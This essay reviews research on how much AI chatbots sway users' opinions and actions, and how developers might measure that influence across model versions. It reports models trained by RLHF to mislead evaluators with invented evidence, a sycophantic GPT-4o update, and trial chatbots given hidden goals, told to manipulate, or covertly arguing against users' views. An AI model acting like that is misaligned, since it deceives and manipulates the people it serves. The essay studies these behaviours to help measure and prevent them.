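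Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after conversations with the models. Conversations about travel produced no such pattern, so the pattern must come from discussing the topic. But the polls narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, while the models did not. People may also have changed their minds for different reasons in the two settings, even when they moved in the same direction.

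The researchers then tested, topic by topic, whether the six models had shifted views differently. One of the 12 tests was significant, but not after correcting for the number of tests. However, each test had only about 43 people per model. A comparison of two groups that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations, so it could easily miss a moderate difference.

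People's opinions of the models differed much more than the models' effects on their views. They found DeepSeek's answers accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 lower than the other models on most of these qualities, yet there was no detectable difference between the two models' effects. In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, people also found a chatbot more convincing than human advisers, but the amount they gave did not differ between the two. It is therefore risky to infer a model's influence from how much users like it.

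The two sets of results are compatible. Chen and colleagues found leads of a few percentage points, which the smaller experiment would probably have missed. Also, models told to persuade argue as hard as they can, while models that only discuss a topic may all mention much the same facts.

### Capability and scale

A more capable model may know more relevant facts and respond better to objections. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarizes experiments on nine controversial topics in which more capable models were better at changing people's opinions. Less persuasive models often strengthened the view a person already held. But the companies that build the most capable models may also do the most post-training, so this correlation can't show whether capability or post-training explains the difference.

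Hackenburg and colleagues separated the effect of scale, measured as the amount of computation in a model's initial training, from that of post-training by giving open models of different sizes the same basic post-training. Among these models, each tenfold increase in computation raised persuasion by 1.83 points on a 100-point scale (interval 1.42 to 2.25). Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, the gain was 0.32 points (interval −1.18 to 1.85). Scale seems to help when everything else is equal, but other differences among commercial models can hide its effect.

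Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive. Both of their experiments tested Grok 4, so it can serve as a rough baseline. On the minimum wage, OpenAI's model went from 1.0 point behind Grok 4 in August to 3.8 points ahead in November. Google's lead over Grok 4 grew from 1.4 to 2.9 points, and Anthropic's from 3.2 to 6.0. This fits their conclusion, but chance could explain each of these changes. The changes could also come from the November models' new post-training or the different mix of participants, rather than from greater capability.

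### Post-training

The best evidence that post-training matters comes from Hackenburg and colleagues, who tested two versions of GPT-4o that differ only in post-training. The August 2024 version shifted people's opinions by 8.6 points and the March 2025 version by 11.8. When a single experiment compared the two directly, the gap was 3.5 points. Across all the models, a tenfold increase in computation added 1.59 points, so a gain of 3.5 points would take about 160 times as much computation. The March 2025 version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which are probably much larger.

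OpenAI has not published its methods, so the researchers couldn't identify which change was responsible. Information density is probably part of the reason, since the newer version made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use facts. Its share of accurate claims was also 12.5 percentage points lower than the older version's.

The researchers also tried to make models more persuasive. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one the reward model scored highest. This made two open Llama models 2.3 points more persuasive on average. The smaller model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o.

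Training the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations had no detectable effect on persuasion. For commercial models, choosing replies with the reward model raised persuasion by only 0.6 points on average, perhaps because the candidate replies were too similar.

Companies train chatbots to give answers that people rate highly. This could also make the chatbots more influential, even though companies don't normally train them to change people's political opinions.

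### How ratings can reward sounding right

The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has four steps:

1. The model writes two answers to the same question.
2. A person picks the better one.
3. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model that predicts which answer people would pick.
4. They adjust the chatbot so that answers with high predicted ratings become more likely.

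Suppose raters can check the facts on 40% of questions, and always pick the right answer when they can. On the other 60%, they pick whichever answer sounds surer. A confident wrong answer will then beat a hesitant right one in 60% of comparisons. Unless the reward model can distinguish the facts raters could check from those they couldn't, it will learn to score the confident answer higher. Training the language model on those scores will make confident wording more common, since training can change a model's wording much more easily than it can teach the model new facts.

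A reward model can also exaggerate raters' tastes or get them wrong. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that models standing in for human raters chose the more structured answer 89.5% of the time and the wordier one 60.1% of the time, and disagreed with the majority of people in 39.4% of comparisons. On average, features such as length and jargon correlated at 0.36 with the models' choices and −0.12 with people's. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) summarizes earlier findings that raters and reward models also favor lists, bold text, links, emojis and answers that match the user's views.

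*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can make a model's wrong answers more convincing. The researchers trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write computer programs, using rewards meant to resemble human ratings. Evaluators then had 3 minutes to judge each answer or 10 minutes to judge each program.

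Training barely improved correctness, but when the reward model was built from general user preferences, evaluators accepted 70.2% of wrong answers after training, up from 46.7% before. They also accepted 47.9% of wrong programs, up from 29.6%. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often. Models rewarded for true correctness instead gave more correct answers and misled people far less often.

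Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems with this experiment (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). The training code had cut the passages so short that 86 to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question, and the reward model never saw the passage at all. When they re-ran one setup with these problems fixed and a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the tests with human evaluators, and they accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead.

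The original experiment is therefore weak evidence about ordinary training on questions that raters can check. But its flaw resembles a real difficulty with personal advice. A rater who reads "ask your manager for a transfer" can't see how the conversation with the manager goes, so the rating can only reflect how good the advice seems.

Something similar happened in a widely used product in 2025. On April 25, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, and three days later it began withdrawing the update because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

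Users who tried the update before its release liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead with the update.

This version came after the March GPT-4o used in the persuasion experiments, so it can't explain that model's advantage. OpenAI also acknowledged that the update could encourage impulsive actions, but it published no figures on whether anyone followed such advice. The episode is good evidence that user ratings can favor agreement, but only indirect evidence about whether users act on a model's advice.

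*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) points out that earlier evidence was mostly observational, so it was often unclear whether the reward model, the training algorithm or both caused the increase in sycophancy. The paper describes how biased comparisons produce a biased reward model, which then makes the chatbot more sycophantic.

### Default style, and how to test whether it matters

Models from different companies have different advising styles. In *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen*, Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo (2026) had four models advise seven simulated users who had just learned of a relative's dementia. Mistral-Medium wrote about twice as many words as DeepSeek-V3.2. It also offered solutions before exploring the situation, doing so 4.3 times per conversation, compared with 0.7 to 1.0 times for the other three models. An AI judge found no reliable difference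 in how the simulated users' emotions changed, though a comparison with seven users could detect only large differences.

Real users pick up a model's wording. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people discussed a dilemma with a model and then wrote advice about it. Their advice was closer to the messages they had received than to messages the same model had sent someone else about the same dilemma. But people who had used the same company's model did not write detectably more similar advice, so the individual conversation seems to have mattered more than the choice of model.

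Researchers could test whether a style feature explains why people follow one model's advice more often than another's by rewriting both models' advice to match on that feature. Suppose 78% of people follow model A's advice and 70% follow model B's, and A sounds more confident. The table shows a possible result.

| Version of the advice | Follow model A (%) | Follow model B (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
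| Original | 78 | 70 | 8 |
| Reworded, confidence unchanged | 77 | 70 | 7 |
| Reworded, confidence equal | 75 | 73 | 2 |

The middle row is necessary because rewriting the advice gives both versions the rewriter's style, which could narrow the gap even if confidence didn't matter. Here, equalizing confidence closes 5 points of a 7-point gap, so the other 2 points must have another cause, such as better recommendations. If the gap had stayed at 7 points, confidence would not explain it, even if the two models sounded very different.

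Independent readers would have to confirm that the rewriting had not changed the recommendations or the facts. Each of the four reworded groups would also need about 2,400 people for an 80% chance of detecting the 5-point change, because the researchers would be comparing one difference with another.

The experiment with expert debaters was based on similar reasoning. When the AI had to write about as briefly and slowly as the coached debaters, its lead over them disappeared. Nobody seems to have run this kind of test to compare two models giving advice that people asked for.

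### Willingness to recommend

A model can influence more users by making recommendations more often. Suppose one model gives a clear recommendation in 90% of conversations and another in 50%, and people follow 75% of the recommendations they receive. Out of 100 users of each model, about 68 will follow advice from the first and 38 from the second. A study that included only people who had received a recommendation would miss this difference, because it would find the same 75% rate for both models.

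Persuasion experiments can't detect this cause because they instruct every model to take a side. In the two experiments by Chen and colleagues, a model declined only once, when Claude discussed both sides instead.

Without such instructions, models differ in what they recommend. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Your Choice of AI Shapes Your Decisions* describes a test in which eight models advised whether to report a colleague who might be impaired at work or handle the matter informally. Gemini shifted sharply toward reporting as the danger rose. Mistral recommended informal handling even when patients or airline passengers might be at risk. But when the researchers switched it to a mode that reasons before answering, it recommended immediate reporting in a dangerous aviation case.

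The test involved no users, but it suggests a problem for any comparison of how often people follow different models' advice. Mistral's advice to speak privately with a colleague is easier to follow than advice to report them, so people might follow it more often for that reason alone.

A study that makes models choose between two actions also can't show whether they would have recommended anything at all. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) avoided this by giving four inexpensive models 11,565 posts from people seeking advice, with almost no instructions. The models could advise the person, validate them or ask a question, and the study treated that choice as part of each model's default behavior.

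### The product around the model

Most people use a model through an app, which adds its own instructions and often memory. These can change how the model behaves even when the model stays the same. OpenAI first responded to the sycophantic GPT-4o by changing ChatGPT's instructions to the model, and the company says this reduced much of the harm before the older version was back in place. OpenAI also saw cases where memory made the sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so in general.

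In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, every model ran in the same chat window inside a survey. This makes the comparison fairer, but it leaves out anything the models' usual apps would add. A model that ranks low in the survey could still have more influence in daily life if its app remembers users' circumstances or if people consult it more often.

Prakash and colleagues compared GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 with Aimee and Ruth, two specialized services for survivors of partner abuse that run on GPT and Claude models. Experts judged 81% of the answers across all four to be ineffective, inaccurate or incomplete, so building a service for a particular group doesn't guarantee good advice. The researchers didn't test whether survivors were more likely to follow advice from the specialized services.

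### Following advice from different models

The head-to-head experiments with real users described above measured political attitudes. No published study seems to have randomly assigned people to different models for advice they wanted and then checked whether they followed it. The UK advice trial asked people about following advice, but it used only GPT-4o.

*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) comes closest to comparing how much different models influence users. Participants chose a pension portfolio, saw a recommendation from either GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4o, and could then revise their choice. But GPT-4 Turbo recommended riskier portfolios than GPT-4o did, so the researchers used the two models to compare aggressive with conservative advice and did not treat the experiment as a test of the models. A cautious saver who rejected GPT-4 Turbo's portfolio because of the risk might have rejected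 the same portfolio from GPT-4o.

*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) measured choices that could affect people's pay, but tested only Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude or a human tried to steer quiz takers toward the right or the wrong answer to each question, with the direction chosen at random. Claude was more successful in both directions, even though the human persuaders could earn a bonus for succeeding. Running the same quiz with several models would show how well each model's users can tell its good advice from its bad advice, though only for trivia and short-term forecasts.

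To compare models on personal advice, researchers could recruit people with a real problem and randomly assign each person to one of six models or to no model. Before the conversations, they would list the steps each person might take, so that they could count the same actions in every group two or three weeks later. Detecting a 4-point difference between two models would take about 1,800 people in each group, or 12,600 in total. Allowing for comparisons between all 15 pairs of models would take somewhat more. Chen and colleagues recruited more than 12,600 people to study two political issues.

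## How influence can be measured during training and before release

Training produces a series of saved copies of a model, called checkpoints. A developer who wants to know whether post-training is making a chatbot more influential would ideally test many of them, but a trial of personal advice with thousands of people per checkpoint is far too slow for that. Faster methods exist, but they help only if their results match what people later do.

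### Separate figures for right and wrong advice

Suppose two models each give right advice to 85 of every 100 users, and their users differ in how often they follow it.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Uptake of right advice (%) | 80 | 75 |
| Uptake of wrong advice (%) | 70 | 40 |
| People acting on right advice, per 100 users | 68 | 63.75 |
| People acting on wrong advice, per 100 users | 10.5 | 6 |
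| Overall uptake (%) | 78.5 | 69.75 |

A model could have the same overall uptake as model A, 78.5%, but be better on both counts, with 85% uptake when it is right and about 42% when it is wrong. A useful measure therefore reports both figures rather than only the gap between them (discrimination).

Even then, the choice depends on the models' accuracy and on the stakes. Replacing A with B stops 4.5 people from acting on wrong advice but leads 4.25 to ignore right advice, so B is better if acting on wrong advice does about as much harm as acting on right advice does good. If both models were right 95% of the time, B would stop only 1.5 people from acting on wrong advice and lead 4.75 to ignore right advice. B would then be better only if the harm were more than three times the benefit.

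Uptake of wrong advice is also harder to measure, because most users never receive any. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in uptake from 70% to 60%, researchers need about 350 people with wrong advice in each group, which means roughly 2,400 users of each model. Planting errors, as Kim and colleagues did with their trivia questions, reduces the number of users needed, but planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones a model makes by itself.

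Evaluators can also have the model argue both for and against a claim. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for it or against it. Across several models, arguing against the theory was not consistently more persuasive than arguing for it, although it produced more of the very large changes in belief. Participants also reported more trust in AI after it had promoted a conspiracy. If the researchers had tested only the arguments against conspiracies, the models' influence would have looked entirely beneficial.

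For questions with no agreed answer, the deliberative polls that Hewitt and colleagues used could serve as a substitute standard, although the researchers advise against training a model to match them.

### Scoring transcripts

The cheapest method is to have an AI model read transcripts and count features such as factual claims or suggestions. A developer could do this for every checkpoint. Counting factual claims has the strongest evidence behind it, because the number of claims accounted for most of the variation in persuasion across the groups of debaters, canvassers and AI models described earlier.

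Signs of manipulation in a conversation are poor predictors of how much it changes a person's beliefs. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) scored 1,035 conversations between people and GPT-4o, using prompts from four earlier projects on detecting manipulation and persuasion. Eight of the nine scores had no detectable relationship with how far people's beliefs moved. The ninth, a rating of overall persuasiveness from 1 to 5, had a correlation of 0.137 with belief change, accounting for about 2% of the variation.

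Transcripts alone can give a misleading picture of influence. In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, donations did not differ detectably between people advised by a chatbot and people advised by humans, although someone who saw only the transcripts would probably have expected the chatbot to have more influence. The chatbot wrote about eight times as many words as the human advisers and affirmed what people wanted to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the humans.

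In the same experiment, the researchers also put the donation decision to the model directly, and it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. When it advised people, it suggested an average of £36.70. Asking a model what it would recommend, without simulating the conversation, is therefore a poor guide to what it will recommend once a user has said what they would like to do.

### Simulated users

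Developers can avoid recruiting people by having a second model play the user and decide whether to follow the advice. This works only if simulated users make decisions as people do, and the evidence so far is discouraging.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulators with 451 people on the same tasks. The simulated users were more cooperative than the real ones, showed less frustration and gave more positive feedback. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) uses 2,790 real sales conversations with known purchase outcomes. After a sales pitch, simulated customers were still weighing the decision 75% of the time, compared with 45% for real customers. The paper concludes that simulators can reproduce how customers talk without reproducing how they decide, and that they are least accurate for customers who decide not to buy.

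For advice, the most relevant question is whether simulated users respond to wrong answers as people do. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) uses 1,777 real chatbot conversations in which the assistant had challenged or endorsed a user's belief, and compares the user's actual next message with one from a simulator built on the model GPT-6 Luna. The table shows how often the real and simulated users disputed what the assistant had said or insisted on their own position.

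| Assistant's reply | Real users (%) | Simulated users (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Challenged the user, and was right | 19.3 | 21.1 |
| Challenged the user, and was wrong | 23.8 | 48.8 |
| Endorsed the user's view, and was right | 7.2 | 16.2 |
| Endorsed the user's view, and was wrong | 12.2 | 58.1 |

Real users objected about 5 points more often when the assistant was wrong. Simulated users objected 28 or 42 points more often, apparently because the simulator used its own knowledge of the facts to correct the assistant, sometimes disputing the belief it was supposed to simulate. A developer who relied on this simulator could mistake model A for model B, because the simulated users would reject wrong advice that real people accept.

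The exact numbers are uncertain, partly because an AI model judged which replies were right. With a different judge, the gap for real users who had been challenged was 13 points. Objecting in a chat also differs from declining to act. But the problem isn't limited to one simulator, since others built on GPT and Claude models also objected more when the assistant was wrong. Telling the simulator to use only what the user had shown they knew narrowed its gap from 41 points to 31.

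### Models that predict belief change

Shen and colleagues also tested whether a model can estimate influence directly. Their dataset, PUPPET, comes from conversations about everyday questions, such as whether to start investing. In some versions, GPT-4o had a hidden goal that was either good for the person or bad for them, such as encouraging risky investments. People rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after talking. Four models then read each transcript and the first rating, and predicted the second.

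The predicted changes correlated with the real ones at 0.38 to 0.46, far more strongly than any of the manipulation scores did. But the predictions were still poor for individuals. Their typical error (root mean square) was 20 to 22 points, compared with about 22 for guessing the average change every time. Adding people's demographic details and personality scores did not reliably improve the predictions.

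A developer comparing two checkpoints compares averages, where random errors largely cancel out. Over 1,000 conversations, an error of 20 points per person shrinks to about 0.6. Averaging doesn't remove systematic errors, though. GPT-4o underestimated the average change by 1.3 points and Llama 3.1 overestimated it by 2.8, which is as large as many of the differences a developer would be looking for. Such an error would cancel out if it were the same for both checkpoints. But Llama's predictions were worse when the assistant had a harmful goal, so a change in a chatbot's manner could alter the error and be mistaken for a change in influence.

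These models also take the person's side of the conversation as input, which may show that the person is being persuaded. A new checkpoint has no such conversations until people talk with it, so the developer needs either recruited participants or simulated users, with the faults described above.

There is some evidence that such predictions reflect real causes of persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues used predicted persuasiveness to choose a chatbot's replies, two open models became more persuasive, though commercial models gained little. Neither project tested whether the predictions also apply to what people do.

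### Nine trials at Google DeepMind

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published test of this sort. This Google DeepMind project is separate from the five-day relationship trial. It consists of nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro, one for each combination of subject (public policy, finance or health) and country (the UK, the US or India), with 10,101 participants in total. Some of the results first appeared in the model card, the document in which the company describes a new model.

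People first rated a view, such as their support for a policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three groups. The first read cards that favored one side. The second talked with the model, which had a hidden goal of moving them toward one side but was instructed not to deceive them. The third talked with a version that was also instructed to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, and casting doubt on other sources of information.

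Afterwards, people gave their view again and made two choices about acting on it. One of these involved a bonus payment:

- In the policy studies, they could donate part of a bonus of about £3 to a campaign group.
- In the finance studies, they could stake an extra bonus of about £1 on the way they had divided money between a steady fund and a risky one.
- In the health studies, they could give up part of a bonus for a trial supply of a food supplement.

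Participants believed the money was at stake, but the researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements. The table gives the percentage of people with each outcome, calculated from the published counts. "Strengthened" covers people who began neutral or on the promoted side and moved at least halfway to the end of the scale. "Flipped" covers people who began on the other side and crossed the midpoint.

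| Subject and outcome | Cards | AI with hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: view strengthened | 47 | 55 | 56 |
| Policy: view flipped | 31 | 46 | 49 |
| Policy: willing to sign a petition | 34 | 39 | 40 |
| Policy: donated | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| Finance: view strengthened | 17 | 42 | 49 |
| Finance: view flipped | 35 | 62 | 65 |
| Finance: asked for a financial adviser | 17 | 19 | 20 |
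| Finance: staked the bonus | 52 | 60 | 62 |
| Health: view strengthened | 58 | 50 | 59 |
| Health: view flipped | 46 | 41 | 55 |
| Health: asked for a health adviser | 20 | 21 | 21 |
| Health: paid for the supplement | 10 | 10 | 11 |

The AI had a large effect on views about investing, a moderate one on views about policy, and no consistent advantage over the cards on health. Its effects on behavior were smaller. Of the three choices about money, only the choice to stake the bonus differed detectably between the AI and the cards.

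An AI judge then counted manipulative cues in the policy conversations. It found at least one in 8.8% of the model's messages when the model had only a hidden goal, and in 30.3% when the model was instructed to manipulate. Yet none of the four policy outcomes differed detectably between these two groups. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that how often a model uses manipulative cues does not consistently predict how much it changes people's views or behavior.

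The evidence against counting cues comes mainly from one model discussing one subject, policy. The gap between the two AI groups in flipped policy views was about 3 points, with a 95% interval from roughly −3 to 9, so the extra cues could have had a modest effect. The instruction to manipulate changed more minds about health and strengthened more views about investing, but the researchers did not count cues in those conversations.

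People were less likely to move toward the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on other sources. Individual cues were not randomized, so these correlations may not be causal. For example, the model may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting.

Counting cues can't replace measuring influence, and a developer who relies on the count could be falsely reassured. Training that took this model from the manipulative version's cue rate to the other version's would cut the share of messages with cues by 71%, but people's views on policy might shift almost as much as before. Counting cues is still worthwhile because Akbulut and colleagues consider manipulation wrong even when it fails.

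The count can also be inaccurate. The AI judge was 95% accurate on clear examples and 57% accurate on a set of difficult ones. When simulated users replaced people, cues appeared in 22.3% and 64.5% of messages for the two versions, more than twice the rates with real participants. A developer who used simulated users would correctly identify which version produced more cues but would greatly overstate how often they appeared.

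Results from one country did not reliably predict results in another. Indian participants differed from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, Indian participants were more likely to take the actions offered, even though fewer of them strengthened their views, so belief change would have been a misleading proxy for behavior.

Even trials on this scale don't provide the two figures in the first table. Neither fund was the right choice, nor were any of the supplements or policies, so the researchers could not measure uptake of right and wrong advice separately. The comparison group read one-sided cards instead of receiving nothing, so the results measure how much more the AI influenced people than the cards did.

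### The size of a trial, and which checkpoints to test

Suppose a developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise in uptake from 73.6% to 77.7% between two checkpoints, the same gain as from personalization in the UK advice trial. The number of people in each group is:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and 7.85 follows from the 80% chance and the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The result is 7.85 × (0.194 + 0.173) / 0.041², or about 1,700. Because the difference is squared, this number depends heavily on the size of the change the developer wants to detect.

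| Rise from 73.6% (points) | People per group |
|---|---|
| 2 | 7,400 |
| 4.1 | 1,700 |
| 10 | 260 |

If 5% of people don't answer the follow-up survey, as in the UK trial, the developer has to recruit about 1,800 per group. Paying 3,600 people for half an hour at £12 an hour would cost £21,600 before fees and staff time, a very small sum compared with the cost of training a leading model. The two or three weeks before people can report what they did are a bigger obstacle, because the developer may have trained the model further by then.

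At that price, a full trial makes sense for perhaps four versions: the checkpoint just before training on human ratings, the one just after, the candidate for release, and the model already in use. That would take about 7,200 people. Comparing the first two would show whether training on ratings had raised uptake, and comparing the last two would show how the release would change it.

Between those points, the developer could use groups of 260 to look for large changes. It should compare each checkpoint with the same early version, because gradual changes are easy to miss. If uptake rose by 1 point at each of ten checkpoints, comparing any two neighboring checkpoints would probably miss the increase, but comparing the last checkpoint with the early version would have an 80% chance of detecting it. The developer could also score transcripts from every checkpoint, mainly to help decide which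 ones to test with people.

Part of a chatbot's influence fades within weeks, so measuring it on the day of the conversation is faster but doesn't capture how much will last. Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained after a month. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), a chatbot's effect fell from 0.363 to 0.206 scale points over five weeks, so 57% remained. Because these rates differ so much, a developer can't estimate the lasting effect by multiplying a same-day result by a standard fraction.

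### After release

Once a model is in use, a company can easily find enough people for a study. It can give randomly chosen users the new version and leave the rest on the old one. But it can't easily see what users do after they close the app, so it still has to ask them or find records of their actions. By then, some of them will have acted on bad advice.

Observing ordinary use is valuable because a model's influence there can differ greatly from its influence in a test. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three chatbots. The first covertly argued against the person's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second was an ordinary chatbot, and the third was an ordinary chatbot followed by a single, openly persuasive conversation.

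Eight weeks of covert arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. A developer who had tested only the open conversation could not have predicted how small the covert effect would be, and adding up the effects of many small conversations would have made the forecast worse.

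The subject may not have come up often, which would have given the chatbot few chances to argue. A persuasion experiment, by contrast, guarantees people's attention to an issue they might never raise themselves. An effect this small would also be very hard to detect before release. A trial would need about 13,600 people in each group if it didn't use people's earlier opinions to reduce the noise.

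Tadepalli (2026) goes further in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, arguing that the persuasion seen in studies does not carry over to the real world, where he finds no evidence of it. This lack of evidence is a weaker argument than the field experiment, because few people have looked for it with a proper comparison group, and election results would not show a change of a few points in how people handle their jobs or health. Baldinger's records of investors who adopted an AI assistant also suggest that advice can change real decisions.

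People who ask for advice raise the subject themselves, like the participants in the open conversation. They may also return to the same problem over several weeks. A field experiment could cover both features by recruiting people who are deciding between two reasonable options, such as swimming or stretching for back pain. The chatbot would favor one option, chosen at random for each person, whenever that person asked about the decision. The researchers would record which option each person was following two months later.

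## Should developers track influence as a property of a model?

Tracking influence would mean measuring it in the same way for each new version of a model and comparing the results, as developers already do for accuracy. The case for doing this has five premises:

1. Models differ in how much they influence users.
2. Scores for accuracy and user satisfaction don't reveal the difference.
3. Even a small difference matters when a chatbot has a billion users.
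4. Developers can measure influence well enough to guide decisions.
5. Tracking influence does more good than harm.

### Differences that other scores miss

Models clearly differ in influence when researchers tell them to persuade. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in post-training were 3.5 points apart in persuasive effect on a 100-point scale. The evidence for a difference is weaker when models only discuss a topic. In an experiment by Hewitt and colleagues, about 44% of the people who discussed policy with a model said the conversation had changed their views, but the researchers found no reliable difference between the six models. No one has yet tested whether models differ in influence when people ask them for advice.

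A developer can use its first few trials to check whether a model's influence changes much from one version to the next. If the share of users who act on the model's advice stayed within a couple of percentage points across four successive versions, the developer could cut back to testing only after large changes in post-training.

There is better evidence that other scores miss differences in influence. In the fund experiment, the model's 99% accuracy when asked neutrally didn't predict that switching its recommendation would move people's choices by 53 points. User ratings also didn't match the models' effects in the discussion experiment.

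### A small difference and a billion users

Suppose a chatbot has a billion users and a fifth of them ask it for personal advice, which is the top of the range Luettgau and colleagues cite. If a new version raises uptake by one percentage point, 2 million more people act on its advice. If 10% of the advice is wrong and the increase is the same for right and wrong advice, 200,000 of them act on a mistake.

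These numbers are large, but they don't show how much the change matters. In the UK trial, people who had discussed a personal problem were no better off a few weeks later than people who had chatted about a hobby. If most advice makes little difference to people's lives, the main concern is the small share that leads to serious mistakes.

The one-point increase also has to occur in ordinary use, where the eight-week experiment with covert political arguments suggests effects can be far smaller than in a test. King (2026) similarly warns in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that behavior in Google DeepMind's own controlled trials doesn't necessarily predict behavior in the real world.

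Scale also matters because a new version of a model can push all its users in the same direction. Some human advisers tell people to save too much for retirement and others too little, so their errors partly cancel out across a country. If a popular chatbot starts recommending slightly too little, the error doesn't cancel out across its users. Even a modest influence could change how much a whole generation saves.

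### How precise the existing trials are

Google DeepMind already runs trials with people while it develops models. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a study of 610 people. Some talked with a chatbot that was instructed to persuade them and could use manipulative tactics, while the rest read cards with arguments about the same topic. On most measures, both Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, changed people's views and behavior more than the cards did. The difference between the two models was not statistically significant.

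This is weak evidence that the models are equally influential. The report gives 421 people for the chatbot condition and 189 for the cards. If 421 people talked with each model, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 10 percentage points in an outcome that occurs in half of people. If the 421 were split between the two models, the difference would have to be about 14 points for the same chance of detection. Either way, the study would probably have missed a difference the size of the 4-point gain from personalization in the UK advice trial.

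The company's nine later trials had only about 370 people per group. A single study with groups of that size can reliably detect differences of around 10 points.

The result of comparing a model with cards also depends on how good the cards are. In the health studies, 41% of people who started on the other side switched after talking with the AI that had only a hidden goal, compared with 46% of those who read the cards. The health cards looked like reviews from focus groups, and Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may have found these more appealing than the search results and analysts' opinions on the other cards. The policy cards persuaded only 31% of people who started on the other side to switch. If the health cards had done the same, the AI would have appeared to have a 10-point advantage.

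A developer that wants to track changes in influence should compare each new version with an old one, using the same tasks and the same pool of participants. Trials of the current size can detect a large increase, which may be enough to decide whether to delay a release.

### Objections to tracking

People ask for advice because they want it to influence them, so an increase in a model's influence may be good. If smokers become more likely to follow a chatbot's advice to quit, developers should not want to reverse the change. This is the main reason to measure separately how often users follow correct and incorrect advice.

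Google DeepMind answers the objection differently, by distinguishing manipulation from beneficial persuasion. In King's account, beneficial persuasion uses facts to help people make choices in their own interest, while manipulation exploits their vulnerabilities to trick them into harmful choices. Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of harm from manipulation. It always does "process harm", because it undermines a person's ability to reason, but it does "outcome harm" only if it works and the result is bad for the person.

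These distinctions leave out honest mistakes. Suppose a chatbot calmly tells a woman the wrong rule about her pension, and she acts on it because the answer is clear and specific, then loses money. The chatbot hasn't manipulated her, so a test that only looks for manipulation would miss this kind of influence.

Another objection is that influence depends on the user as well as the model, so no single number can describe a model's influence. The nine trials support this, since the same model's effects varied by subject and country. However, British and American participants did not detectably differ in 9 of 14 comparisons. The app around a model can also affect its influence.

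But a drug's effect also depends on the patient, and trials can still estimate its average effect in a defined group. The objection rules out a single score that doesn't specify the users or the subject, but a developer could publish a set of results instead. Comparing two versions of a model on three subjects in three countries, with 1,800 recruits per group, would take 32,400 people. At £6 each, this would cost about £194,000 before fees and staff time. A leading developer could afford that for a major release, though a small company might not be able to.

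Publishing influence scores could also lead advertisers to choose the most influential model, or product teams to train for influence. Such training can work, since the reward model that Hackenburg and colleagues built to predict persuasion also made two open models more persuasive. However, a company that sells things can already compare chatbots by assigning customers to them at random and counting purchases, so keeping the scores secret would do little to stop it and would leave the public less informed.

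The risk depends a lot on what a developer publishes. A trial with people takes days or weeks, which is too slow for choosing between thousands of possible replies, but an automatic predictor can score them in seconds. It would therefore be sensible to publish trial methods and results but keep the best predictors private. King reports that Google DeepMind has released all the materials needed to run its trials with people.

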